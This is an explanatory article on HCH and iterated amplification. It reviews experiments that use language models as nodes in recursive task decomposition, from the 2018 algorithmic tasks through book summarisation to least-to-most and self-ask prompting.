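# Language models as base nodes in recursive task decomposition, and what the results imply for HCH

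## What is HCH, and why test it with language models?

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. A person receives a question and, before answering, may put subquestions to copies of themselves, who may do the same with further copies. The people form a tree, with one person at the top and, at the bottom, people who answer without asking anyone. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed HCH in 2016 as a precise way to describe what a person would conclude after far more thought than one person can manage. Nobody can build the full tree, because its size has no limit.

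A multiplication shows the mechanics. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey by a research organisation that worked on scaling up careful thinking with machine learning, uses the question "What is 351 × 5019?" One natural tree for it looks like this:

- Question: what is 351 × 5019?
  - What is 300 × 5019? Answer: 1,505,700
  - What is 50 × 5019? Answer: 250,950
  - What is 1 × 5019? Answer: 5,019
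- Combined answer: 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5,019 = 1,761,669

The copy who receives 300 × 5019 may still find it too hard, ask another copy for 3 × 5019, and add two zeros to the reply of 15,057. That other copy never learns that the original question was 351 × 5019. Each person's place in the tree is a node, and a node that answers directly is a leaf. The depth of the tree is the number of levels below the top question, here two. In Ought's version, each worker has 15 minutes and a budget caps the total number of workers, while HCH has no such cap.

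The broader idea behind HCH is factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as breaking sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. Ought asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 equally able assistants who each have 15 minutes of their own but reply instantly. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the tree contains 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, more than a working year. A person who spent that year on an unfamiliar branch of physics would learn the subject along the way, but nobody in the tree has more than 15 minutes to learn it. How much of that person's work the tree could reproduce is an open question.

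### Iterated amplification

Christiano wanted HCH as a target for training. A machine learning system needs a training signal, such as correct answers to copy or a score to raise, and for some tasks people can supply neither. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. The paper proposes iterated amplification, which lets a human, H, use the model being trained, X. Given a question, H asks X a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, and then gives a final answer. The paper calls this combined system Amplify(X). The researchers then train X to produce in one step the answer that Amplify(X) reached in many.

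Repeating the procedure makes the model stand in for a deeper and deeper tree:

1. At the start X gives random answers, so Amplify(X) is no better than H alone. X learns to copy the answers that H can give without help.
2. H's helpers now answer roughly as H would alone. Amplify(X) therefore behaves like a person with a team, a tree of depth one, and X learns to copy that.
3. The helpers now behave like people with teams of their own. Amplify(X) behaves like a tree of depth two, although H still makes only a handful of calls.

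Each further round adds a level. The process settles once X already answers exactly as a human who could consult X would, because another round then changes nothing. This condition defines HCH. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, provided that the model predicts perfectly on every possible input, which would take unlimited data, model capacity and training time. Real training introduces errors in every round, because X copies imperfectly and the next round builds on the copy.

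### The three jobs of a node

A node that uses helpers splits the question into subquestions, answers the subquestions that reach it, and combines the replies. A base that is too weak can fail at any of these steps, and the multiplication example shows that the failures look different from inside the tree.

Suppose a weak node splits 351 × 5019 into 35 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, treating the 35 in 351 as 35 instead of 350. Even if both replies and the addition are correct, the result is 180,684, about a tenth of the right answer, and more skilled nodes further down can't fix it. An error in answering is more local. If the problem is split correctly into 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, but a leaf drops a zero and returns 25,095 for 50 × 5019, only one of the three replies is wrong, and the total is 1,535,814. If the replies are all correct but the combining node leaves out the last one, the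 total is 1,756,650, which is close enough to the correct 1,761,669 to look right.

Ought makes the same point about people. A mistake by the person at the top ruins the answer, and a wrong reply from lower down travels upward if the person who receives it is careless. The risk grows with the size of the tree. If every node must be right and each is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, a tree of 13 nodes succeeds about 88% of the time and a tree of 100 nodes about 37%. Ought adds that the tree can fail even when every worker acts sensibly on what they can see, because nobody sees all of it.

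Arithmetic makes the scheme look easier than it is, because everyone knows how to split a product and add up the parts. Christiano and colleagues work through a harder case, the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. The top-level subquestions are how useful each design is, what it costs in total, and what risks it carries. A weak node might not think to ask about risks. Even with good answers to all three, the node that combines them has to decide how much money a shorter journey is worth and what kind of risk is acceptable. The scheme puts a human at that node to make these value judgements.

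### The threshold claim and its rival

Much of the case for amplification depends on the threshold claim, which holds that once nodes are capable enough, a large enough tree of them can do far more than any one of them could alone. Below that threshold, extra calls mostly compound mistakes. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano makes the scheme's prospects depend on whether large enough teams of humans can carry out arbitrarily complicated reasoning. The rival view is that a tree never becomes much more capable than its nodes, because hard problems need someone who understands them, and each node sees too little of the problem to do so.

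Both sides can accept that a team does somewhat better than its members, but they disagree about what happens when the rounds repeat. Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies working together are 10% better than one, that is enough to train on. If each round added 10%, 25 rounds would multiply the starting ability almost elevenfold. If the first round added 10% and each later gain were half the one before, the total improvement would never pass about 21%. A measured gain from one round of splitting is compatible with either outcome, so evidence on the threshold claim has to come from varying the depth of the tree or the strength of the base.

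Hubinger argues that amplification can compete with other ways of building AI as long as a human can always break a task they cannot solve into easier ones. It fails if the tasks that matter need flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce. He adds that only the people who would supply the training data need to be able to break tasks down this way, not an arbitrary untrained person.

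One version of the threshold claim is true but of little use. Ought observes that a tree of workers can carry out any computation once it has pointers, which are references to data that a worker can pass along without reading. Each worker only has to perform one step of a simple computer, so the workers could be very limited, but somebody would have to give them the program. The remaining dispute is over whether workers can figure out for themselves how to divide a problem that nobody has yet solved.

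### The 2018 experiments

In 2018 Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification at OpenAI on five small algorithmic tasks. A hand-written program took the place of the human H, splitting each question into subquestions and supplying the rules for combining the answers. The model X was a Transformer, the type of neural network used in today's language models, but it started from random weights and had not been trained on language. X received the whole problem, such as a list of the edges in a graph, while the program could look up only individual facts about it.

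| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after a shuffle of 64 items is applied k times? | Ask for half of k, then for half again from there; add one step if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable at the end of a chain of definitions? | Find its definition, ask for the two variables in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
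| Union find | Which label belongs to this vertex's part of a forest? | Ask for a vertex on the way to the label, then ask for that vertex's label | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-bit strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one vertex to another in a directed graph? | Ask for the first vertex on the path, then for the distance from there; add one | 24,000 |

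Running these splits as a recursive program is inefficient for all five tasks, so the team trained X instead. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, describes the effort of piecing everything together by hand as exponential. Training used four processes that ran side by side. The first answered questions with the program as H and recorded each decision the program made. The second trained a small predictor to imitate those decisions, which kept the number of queries to the program low. The third used the predictor together with X to answer many more questions, and the fourth trained X on the results. Problem size rose from 8 to 64, increasing each time X predicted at least 85% of its training answers correctly.

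X learned all five tasks. Amplification came close to matching an ordinary supervised network trained on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question. The supervised network needed tens of millions of examples, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program and was never given correct final answers as labels. Christiano and colleagues conclude that learning how to split a task can be much easier than learning the task itself, and they expect this to hold for realistic tasks.

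Their measurements by depth show that each level builds on the one below. On permutation powering, the amplified system quickly became perfect at squaring and cubing a shuffle, which needs no help from X. At each further depth, it did slightly worse than X did one level down, because each answer depends on several correct answers from X. X always scored below the amplified system it was copying.

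This result supports the threshold claim, but under favourable conditions. The model learned to answer questions from scratch only because a program with the correct way to split each task built in did the other two jobs. The researchers say the experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. They also chose the training questions so that every subquestion was itself likely to be a training question, which a designer could not count on for an open-ended problem.

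### Language models as the stand-in

Most later work with language models keeps the tree but drops the training. A researcher prompts an existing model to split a question, prompts it again to answer each part, and prompts it once more to combine the answers. The model itself doesn't change. Training made the 2018 scheme practical to run. Without it, every extra level requires more model calls, and this work doesn't test whether a model could learn to do what the tree does. But using a fixed model is closer to HCH in one respect. The human in HCH also stays the same at every node and never improves, so a tree that uses one fixed model is HCH with the model in the human's place.

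Language models also suit the role of base node better than the 2018 network did, because one model can do all three jobs in ordinary language. Christiano and colleagues had anticipated that imitating the human on realistic tasks might take a high-quality language model. People are harder to use as nodes. Ought notes that nobody can save a worker's state of mind and restart from it twice, and that a worker who waits for replies either runs out of time or gains extra time to think. Each call to a model starts from only the text the researcher provides, and the researcher can repeat it a thousand times at little cost. Ought's list of projects shows its shift from people to models. Its early tools helped people split questions for one another, and it tried the idea with human participants, but by September 2022 it was publishing a software library and a tutorial for programs made of language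 model calls. One chapter of the tutorial, also titled *Factored Cognition*, gives another reason to split tasks, which is that people can supervise a model's reasoning more easily when they can see it.

The greatest advantage of language models for testing the threshold claim is that experimenters can swap the base node. They can run the same tree with a weaker model and then a stronger one, whereas they cannot make a person slightly less able and hold everything else constant. If a threshold exists within the range of available models, splitting tasks should help models below it little and models above it progressively more. A threshold measured in models would not translate directly into minutes or years of schooling for people, but the shape of the curve relating ability to the benefit of splitting might carry over.

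All of this depends on a fair comparison between the tree's score and the same model's score in one call, on the same questions, with the model free to write out its reasoning before it answers. If a tree answers 70% of a test correctly and the same model answers 75% in one call, decomposition has lowered the score by five points. If the model scores 60% in one call and 70% when used at every node of a tree, decomposition has added ten points. If a stronger model scores 90% in one call, the tree has closed a third of the gap between the two models.

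## What happened when models summarised whole books piece by piece?

In 2021 a team at OpenAI that included Christiano moved from small algorithmic puzzles to a task that no program could do. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise whole novels by summarising passages and then summarising the summaries. They wanted a task that takes people a long time to supervise. A reader needed more than 12 hours to finish a book and another hour to write the summary, over 50 times as long as one small piece of the job.

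GPT-3 could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model works in, and 1,000 English words make about 1,300 of them, so the model could take in a few pages of a novel at once. The method worked around this limit:

1. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, at paragraph breaks where it can.
2. The model summarises each passage in at most 128 tokens.
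3. The program joins 10 to 13 neighbouring summaries into a new text, and the model summarises that text.
4. The joining and summarising repeat until one summary covers the whole book.

A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, so the model also reads the summaries of earlier passages, as many as fit. When it summarises pages 5 and 6, it gets the summaries of pages 1 to 4. A leaf is therefore only partly isolated, because it has a rough account of the story so far but no information about what comes next. Of a node's three jobs, the program does the splitting and the model does the answering and combining. Answering and combining need the same skill here because every node summarises a text.

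People trained the model on one node at a time. At first, labelers read a node's text and wrote a summary for the model to imitate. Later they compared two of the model's own summaries and picked the better one, which took about a third as long as writing one. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-3 to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. Labelers judged each summary only against the text given to that node, so they judged the upper nodes' summaries without reading the book. Wu and colleagues describe the method as iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They did not train the model to give the whole tree's answer in one call, because that would have needed a context window large enough for a book.

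### A 100,000-word book, level by level

The team aimed to shrink the text 5 to 10 times at each level, and somewhat less at the top. A novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens. With summary lengths that fit the team's limits, it shrinks like this:

| Level | Tokens to read | Calls | Tokens per summary | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages of the book | 130,000 | 217 | 100 | 21,700 |
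| Batches of passage summaries | 21,700 | 20 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Batches of those summaries | 3,000 | 3 | 200 | 600 |
| Whole book | 600 | 1 | 200 | 200 |

The final summary has about 150 words, roughly 1/650 of the book's length. The team's trees averaged about 200 leaves and 20 nodes on the level above, and usually had three levels above the leaves. Nine in ten model calls happen at the leaves. In a tree of that height, a fact reaches the final summary only if the model keeps it in four calls in a row, and in the first call the model has to judge the fact's importance from about two pages of text.

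### How good the summaries were

The main test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. They agreed nearly 80% of the time on which model summaries were better. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on over 5% of its summaries and 5 on over 15%, but its average was still well below that of the human summaries.

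The researchers ran the same procedure with a model of 6 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised the 175-billion model's ratings well above those of a version that had only imitated labelers, while the smaller model gained less. The clearest comparison of size is on BookSum, an older collection of classic books with reference summaries, using ROUGE-1, which scores how many words a summary shares with the reference. With the same splitting and training on the full tree, the 6-billion model scored 36.8 and the 175-billion model 41.5. T5, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained on BookSum itself, fell between them at 39.5.

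Some of the gap may come from memorisation. Wu and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-3 had seen BookSum texts in training, and it had clearly learned about famous books. When they gave it a Harry Potter text with many of the names changed, it still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, before any training on summaries, also answered a set of questions about books and films without any text to read. It beat the best published results on every measure but one, and nearly matched them on that one.

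The 2021 work showed that a tree of model calls could summarise books too long for the model to read in one call. But because those books did not fit, the team could not make the comparison that matters most for HCH, between the tree and the same model reading the whole book at once.

### Errors on the way up

Labelers rated the whole-book summaries lower than the summaries from any single kind of subtask. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate at each level. The labelling rule helps hide these errors because a node that faithfully condenses a wrong summary gets a good rating, so every level can look acceptable on its own while the final summary misdescribes the book.

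Training on the whole tree did not help either. The team began by training only on the "first subtree", meaning the first 10 to 13 passages of a book and the node that combines their summaries. The resulting model did about as well on whole books as one trained on nodes from everywhere in the tree, and its ROUGE-1 score on BookSum was slightly higher, at 43.2. The last full-tree model was worse than the one before it. The researchers had several possible explanations but no firm one. Upper nodes received muddled input, and labelers agreed less when judging it. Only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks were leaves, although leaves make up most of a real tree, and the researchers could not rule out a bug.

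The same team noticed that extra training on leaves generally improved the ratings one level up. They did not measure this systematically, but it fits the other results. The model's skill on leaves seems to have determined how well the upper nodes could do, and training on the upper nodes could not make up for poor input.

Merging also discarded information that readers might want. The team gave summaries to a separate question-answering model and scored its answers by their overlap with reference answers. It scored 21.0 with the summaries from one level below the top and 18.5 with the final summary alone. In a small trial, the researchers added the question to the prompt at every node and told the model to answer it or else summarise whatever was relevant. They judged 29 of 100 questions correctly answerable from the resulting top-level text, against 10 without this change. Including the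 question can help a node select what to keep, but the whole tree has to run again for each question.

### "Her hand" and the details that matter later

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model summarising the passage at a leaf node did not have the rest of the chapter, and it wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". Nothing in the summary would show a higher node that it is wrong.

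A more careful leaf might have limited the damage by passing its uncertainty upward, since the labelling guidelines asked writers to mark uncertain readings in square brackets, such as "[maybe]". The other cases that worried Wu and colleagues are harder to fix. In a mystery novel, an early detail may matter only because of something revealed 200 pages later. Love or resentment may build through many small moments, each too minor for a chapter summary. A competent reader of one passage would leave these details out, since nothing in the passage shows their importance.

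The fixed tree makes this worse than it would be in HCH. A person in HCH who learned the murderer's identity could ask their copies about the early chapters again, whereas Wu's upper nodes have only the summaries they receive. The team considered letting nodes consult the original text, but GPT-3's context window was too short.

Labelers also reported many ordinary mistakes, and most often the model confused characters and credited one with another's actions. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir never mentioned his presidency. The six non-fiction books among the 40 did better, with the 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th highest average ratings. Non-fiction may depend less on links between distant passages, but six books are too few to tell.

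### Merging against one running summary

By 2023 models could follow written instructions well enough to do every node's work without special training. *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared merging with a simpler method on 100 recently published books. In the simpler method, the model reads the book chunk by chunk and keeps updating one running summary, shortening it when it grows too long. Annotators marked 840 coherence errors in GPT-4's running summaries and 353 in its merged ones, even though a model updating a running summary always has a summary of what came before. Typical errors were characters who appear without explanation and events without a cause.

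To test more models, the team had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of error in each sentence. The resulting measure, also called BooookScore, is the percentage of sentences without an error. It covers only coherence, because GPT-4 is not given the book. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether merged summaries were faithful to the books. It hired people who had already read one or more of 26 new books to check 3,158 claims from the summaries. The table gives both sets of results for models that read the books in chunks of 2,048 tokens.

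| Base model | Coherent sentences, merging (Chang and colleagues) | Coherent sentences, running summary (Chang and colleagues) | Claims true to the book, merging (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 91.1% | 78.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 | 89.1% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.2% | 67.0% | 71.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 81.5% | 64.5% | 68.7% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 72.4% | Could not do the task | Not tested |

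Updating a running summary is harder than merging summaries, because the model must decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise, while a merging node only has to summarise. GPT-4 scored 6.6 points lower with a running summary than with merging, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mixtral scored about 17 points lower. LLaMA 2 copied text from the book into its running summary until it ran out of room, then ignored the instruction to shorten it. It could still produce summaries by merging, though they were poor and repetitive. How capable a base model must be therefore depends partly on how hard the designer makes each node's job.

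Readers want detail as well as coherence. Annotators preferred GPT-4's running summaries for detail in 83% of pairs, but preferred the merged summaries overall by only 54% to 44%. Claude 2's running summaries were no less coherent than its merged ones when it read 88,000 tokens at a time, because it then had very few updates to make.

*BookAsSumQA* (2025) still used both workflows for books that exceed a model's context window. *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* (2026) reports that models with running summaries still struggle to keep important information over many turns. However, a strong summariser may not always be necessary. In a 20-task check in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 performed about as well when the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote its summaries.

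In *FABLES*, Claude 3 Opus did best, with 90.9% of its claims true to the book. But it summarised most books in a single call, because it read chunks of up to 180,000 tokens and the average book had about 121,000. GPT-4 Turbo read chunks of 100,000 tokens, but only 77.6% of its claims were true, no better than GPT-4 with short chunks. Long chunks alone therefore do not explain Claude's lead. About half of the false claims analysed could be refuted only by indirect reasoning from the story.

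### Three sources of error

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, gave a general account of these failures. They measure a system by the share of a perfect score that it keeps, and write that share as a product:

share kept by the system = task share × aggregator share × model share

The task share is the score an ideal combining step could achieve from ideal answers to the parts, as a fraction of a perfect score. It falls below 1 if the split loses information. The aggregator share is the fraction of that score left when the real combining step replaces the ideal one but still gets ideal answers. The model share is the fraction left after the base's real answers replace the ideal ones. If the three shares are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system gets 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 0.68 of a perfect score. A better base can raise the last two shares, but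 this way of splitting the task will never score above 0.9.

In the novels, a clue that matters 200 pages later lowers the task share. A model that confuses two characters within one passage lowers the model share, and a final summary that reads like a list of events shows a weak combining step.

How a designer words the subtasks also affects the result. To find the second-smallest number in a long list, a designer might tell each worker to return the second-smallest number in its chunk. If one chunk holds 1, 2 and 9 and another holds 5, 7 and 8, the workers return 2 and 7, which isn't enough information for any combining step to identify 2 as the answer. Xu and colleagues used a language model as a planner to rewrite the instructions so that each worker returns its two smallest numbers. The workers then return 1, 2, 5 and 7, and the second-smallest of these is the answer.

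Splitting the input can still work better because a single model gets worse as its input grows. If its losses grow faster than linearly with length, while each chunk adds at most a fixed loss, it follows mathematically that the chunked system does better beyond some length, even with a weaker base model. That length depends on the single model, and is greater for models that handle long contexts better.

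Xu and colleagues tested this on inputs of 128,000 tokens, split into chunks of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table gives the score of one call and the chunked system's best score across all chunk sizes, which makes chunking look slightly better than it is.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B, one call | Llama 3.1 70B, chunked | GPT-4o mini, one call | GPT-4o mini, chunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value by its key | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
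| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Answer open questions about a text | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Summarise a text | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Name a hidden speaker in a script | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Chunking helped on tasks where each worker could do its part using only its own chunk. It did not help with identifying a hidden speaker, because that depends on how people talk to one another across the script. Llama's score on that task fell to 0.04 with chunks of 1,000 tokens.

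The number task gives the threshold claim some support, since Llama 70B scored 0.57 working in chunks while the stronger GPT-4o scored 0.33 in one call. But on a list of only 1,000 tokens, Llama 70B scored 0.63 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.71. Splitting recovered most of the performance the models lost on long lists, but didn't lift either above its short-list score. Llama 3B scored only 0.23 on the short list, so splitting a long list would help it little.

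### Against models that read the whole book

Models with windows of 128,000 tokens or more made it possible to compare merging with summarising a whole book in one call, which Wu's team could not do. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) made this comparison on 194 books published after 2022, using two sizes of Llama 3.1. Its main measure, PRISMA, breaks a summary into separate facts and compares them with the facts in an expert's summary. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 33.2 in one call and 37.8 with merging, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 35.2 and 42.2. Merging therefore helped the larger model more, by 7.0 points against 4.6, and the small model with merging beat the large model in one call. The same pattern held on long legal documents.

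The comparison favours merging in one respect, because many of the one-call summaries missed the ending. The average book had 133,000 tokens, and the researchers cut off whatever did not fit the 128,000-token window.

Merging also helped accuracy less than it helped coverage. Ou and Lapata checked the large model's summaries of one novel by hand and found 59.1% of claims correct with merging and 60.0% with a single call. When merging nodes also received key sentences from the book, the figure rose to 72.7%. One novel is weak evidence, but the gain supports Wu's idea that upper nodes should have access to the original text.

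Splitting also helped on texts that fit in a single call, so length can't be the only reason it works. Kim and Kim (2025), in *NexusSum*, built a pipeline that rewrites dialogue as prose, summarises the text in chunks, and then shortens the result to a target length. They scored the summaries with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare a summary's meaning with a reference. On film scripts averaging about 40,000 tokens, Mistral Large scored 54.8 in one call and 65.7 through the pipeline. On the BookSum novels the scores were 46.4 and 70.7, but these deserve less weight because the average novel had about 159,000 tokens and the one-call score came from earlier studies. In both cases, part of the gain may come from the pipeline's control over summary length.

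Reading a whole book at once remains unreliable too. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports that only 15% to 67% of the content in models' book-length summaries was faithful, depending on the model and the kind of statement, and that a model's size did not reliably predict its score. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave 25 classics whole to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two 2025 models that newer ones have replaced, and compared the results with summaries the same models wrote from memory. Summaries written with the text were fuller on average, but the summaries from memory were often better for *Ulysses* and for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which fills more than half of a million-token window. Fu and colleagues did not test recursive summaries, but their result suggests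 that in any comparison using famous books, BookSum included, a model may be recalling the plot instead of reading it.

Checking a summary is also hard to split into parts. *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries of novels up to about 100,000 tokens long. The test was designed to require comparing events across chapters, so a node that saw only one chapter could not have caught the errors, however capable it was.

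## How much does splitting a question into subquestions add to one model?

Splitting a novel helps partly because each call has less to read. A short question fits easily in one call, so any gain from splitting it has to come from better reasoning. In 2022 several groups tried splitting short questions with language models, mostly from the GPT-3 family, and compared the results with chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning in one continuous call. Chain of thought already lets a model take a problem in steps, so the comparison measures how much explicit subquestions add.

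### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used one prompt to split a problem and another to solve the pieces in order, easiest first. The method needs no training, only a few solved examples at the start of each prompt. Its simplest test is the last-letter task, which involves joining the last letters of the words in a list, so "think, machine, learning" gives "keg".

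For the list "worm, jackson, widow, car", the method works like this:

1. The splitting prompt shows how to cut a sample list into growing pieces. The model cuts the new list the same way, into "worm, jackson", then "worm, jackson, widow", then all four words.
2. The answering prompt holds two solved examples. One joins two letters from scratch, and the other takes the answer for a shorter list and adds a letter. The model answers "mn" for "worm, jackson".
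3. The researchers add that question and its answer to the prompt and ask about "worm, jackson, widow". The model starts from "mn", adds "w" and answers "mnw".
4. The next prompt contains both earlier answers and asks about the whole list. The model adds "r" and answers "mnwr".

The first call splits the question into subquestions, and each later call both answers a subquestion and combines answers. The calls form a chain because each one needs the previous answer. Each call also sees all the earlier subquestions and answers, so the calls aren't isolated from one another.

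The chain-of-thought prompt used the same example lists, which had only two or three words, but its solutions gave every last letter before joining them all at once. Zhou and colleagues tested both prompts on 500 lists of each length with code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model.

| Words in the list | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
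| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

Without any written reasoning, the model got every list wrong. Even with the number of examples raised to eight, and a prompt more than four times as long as the least-to-most one, chain of thought reached only 38.4% on 12-word lists.

A 12-word list takes 11 answering calls. If errors are independent, a score of 74.0% means that each call fails about 2.7% of the time. The model split lists of up to 12 words perfectly, so none of the errors came from splitting. Most came from joining letters. For "gratified, contract, fortitude, blew", the model was given "dte" and "w" but answered "dte" instead of "dtew".

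### Large gains where the split is easy

The results on other tasks varied much more. In the SCAN benchmark, a model translates commands into actions, so "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. Its "length split" tests commands with longer action sequences than those in the training examples. DROP contains questions about passages, and Zhou and colleagues used the ones with numerical answers. GSM8K is a set of school-level maths word problems. All the scores below come from code-davinci-002.

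| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length split | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| DROP, football passages | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| DROP, other passages | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, problems of five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, all problems, with tuned prompts | 68.6% | 68.0% |

On SCAN, the splitting prompt turns "look around right thrice and walk" into "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk". The model then translates each piece, reusing the earlier translations. Both methods had the same 14 examples of how to translate commands, and least-to-most had eight more showing how to split them. Specialised systems for SCAN had needed over 15,000 training examples. The model had a little help from a script, which expanded the shorthand it wrote for repeated actions.

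The tasks at the top of the table can be split by a fixed rule. A person can cut a list of words into progressively longer lists without knowing the last letter of any word, and can cut a SCAN command at "and" without knowing what "thrice" means. Word problems have no such rule. In one example from the GSM8K prompts, Mohamed is twice 30 years old, and four years ago Kody was half Mohamed's age. The problem is to find Kody's age now. The subquestions are how old Mohamed is (60), how old he was four years ago (56) and how old Kody was then (28). Adding four years gives 32. Each subquestion is a step in the solution, in the right order, so a model that can write them has already done most of the reasoning.

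Zhou and colleagues came to the same view. With least-to-most prompting, their model solved 62% of GSM8K problems using its own splits, and they report that it could eventually solve almost all the rest once a person supplied the split. They comment that whoever can break a problem into simpler ones has in effect solved it. The result calls for some caution, because someone who knows the answer can keep rewording a split until it works, and the wording may give away part of the solution. Still, it suggests that splitting is the weak step on this task, and nobody outside an HCH tree can step in to do it.

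Even the small GSM8K gain depends on the prompt. It came from a prompt with a single example that took two steps to solve. On two-step problems, least-to-most did slightly worse than chain of thought (74.5% against 76.7%), and its advantage appeared mainly on problems of five or more steps. With this prompt, the model wrote the subquestions and answers in one continuous output, so extra calls can't explain the gain. The advantage disappeared when the researchers wrote separate splitting and answering prompts with several examples from the GSM8K training set. Most test problems then needed no more steps than the examples did. Subquestions seem to have helped the model solve problems longer than its examples, and longer examples had much the same effect.

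DROP falls in between, probably because most of its questions are trivial to split. One passage lists 93,000 Mormons, 25,000 Jewish adherents and 12,000 Muslims, and the question is how many more Mormons there were than Muslims. With chain of thought, the model took 25,000 as the number of Muslims and answered 68,000. With least-to-most, it looked up each number in its own step and correctly answered 81,000. Of the 20 least-to-most failures on DROP that Zhou and colleagues examined, 13 came from a wrong answer to a subquestion, four from a bad split, and three from an error in the test's official answer.

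People also did more of the splitting than is apparent from these scores, because they wrote the examples of how to split each kind of problem. Examples of splitting maths problems do not help a model split "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so each new kind of question needs new examples. The person in HCH would have to split new kinds of questions without such examples.

### The same method on weaker models

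Zhou and colleagues ran the same prompts on three GPT-3 models. The last-letter scores below come from slightly longer prompts with four examples, and the text-davinci-002 scores are from 100 test cases per task.

| Base model | SCAN, chain of thought | SCAN, least-to-most | 12-word lists, chain of thought | 12-word lists, least-to-most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 | 16.2% | 99.7% | 37.4% | 76.6% |
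| text-davinci-002 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 14.0% | 66.0% |
| code-davinci-001 | 0.0% | 60.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The SCAN results support the threshold claim. Code-davinci-001 translated none of the test commands correctly with chain-of-thought prompting but scored 60.7% with least-to-most prompting, far more than the strongest of the three models scored in one call. The score still depended heavily on the base model, since the two weaker models scored 24 and 39 points below the strongest with the same least-to-most prompts.

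On the last-letter task, code-davinci-001 gained almost nothing, getting only 19.6% of four-word lists right with least-to-most. Those lists take three answering calls, so each call must have succeeded about 58% of the time. At that rate, the eleven calls for a 12-word list would all succeed about 0.25% of the time, close to the 0.1% that Zhou and colleagues measured. For code-davinci-002, the same calculation from the 12-word score gives a success rate of nearly 98% per call. A base model can therefore be below the threshold on one task and above it on another, even when both are equally easy to split, because what matters is how reliably it does the particular small step that the split leaves to it.

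### Self-ask and decomposed prompting

Least-to-most prompting has the model list all the subquestions before answering any of them. This is awkward for a question such as "Who was president of the United States when superconductors were discovered?", because the second subquestion needs a year that only the first can supply. In self-ask, a method Ofir Press and colleagues introduced in 2022 to address this, the model writes one follow-up question, answers it, and then decides what to ask next. It would first ask when superconductors were discovered (1911) and then who was president in 1911 (William Howard Taft).

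Follow-up questions are clearly marked in the text, so a program can also send them to a search engine and paste in the results. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, direct prompting and chain of thought both failed on the superconductor question, while self-ask got it right. The difference was smaller over whole tests. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports a gain over chain of thought of a few percentage points on three sets of questions that need several facts.

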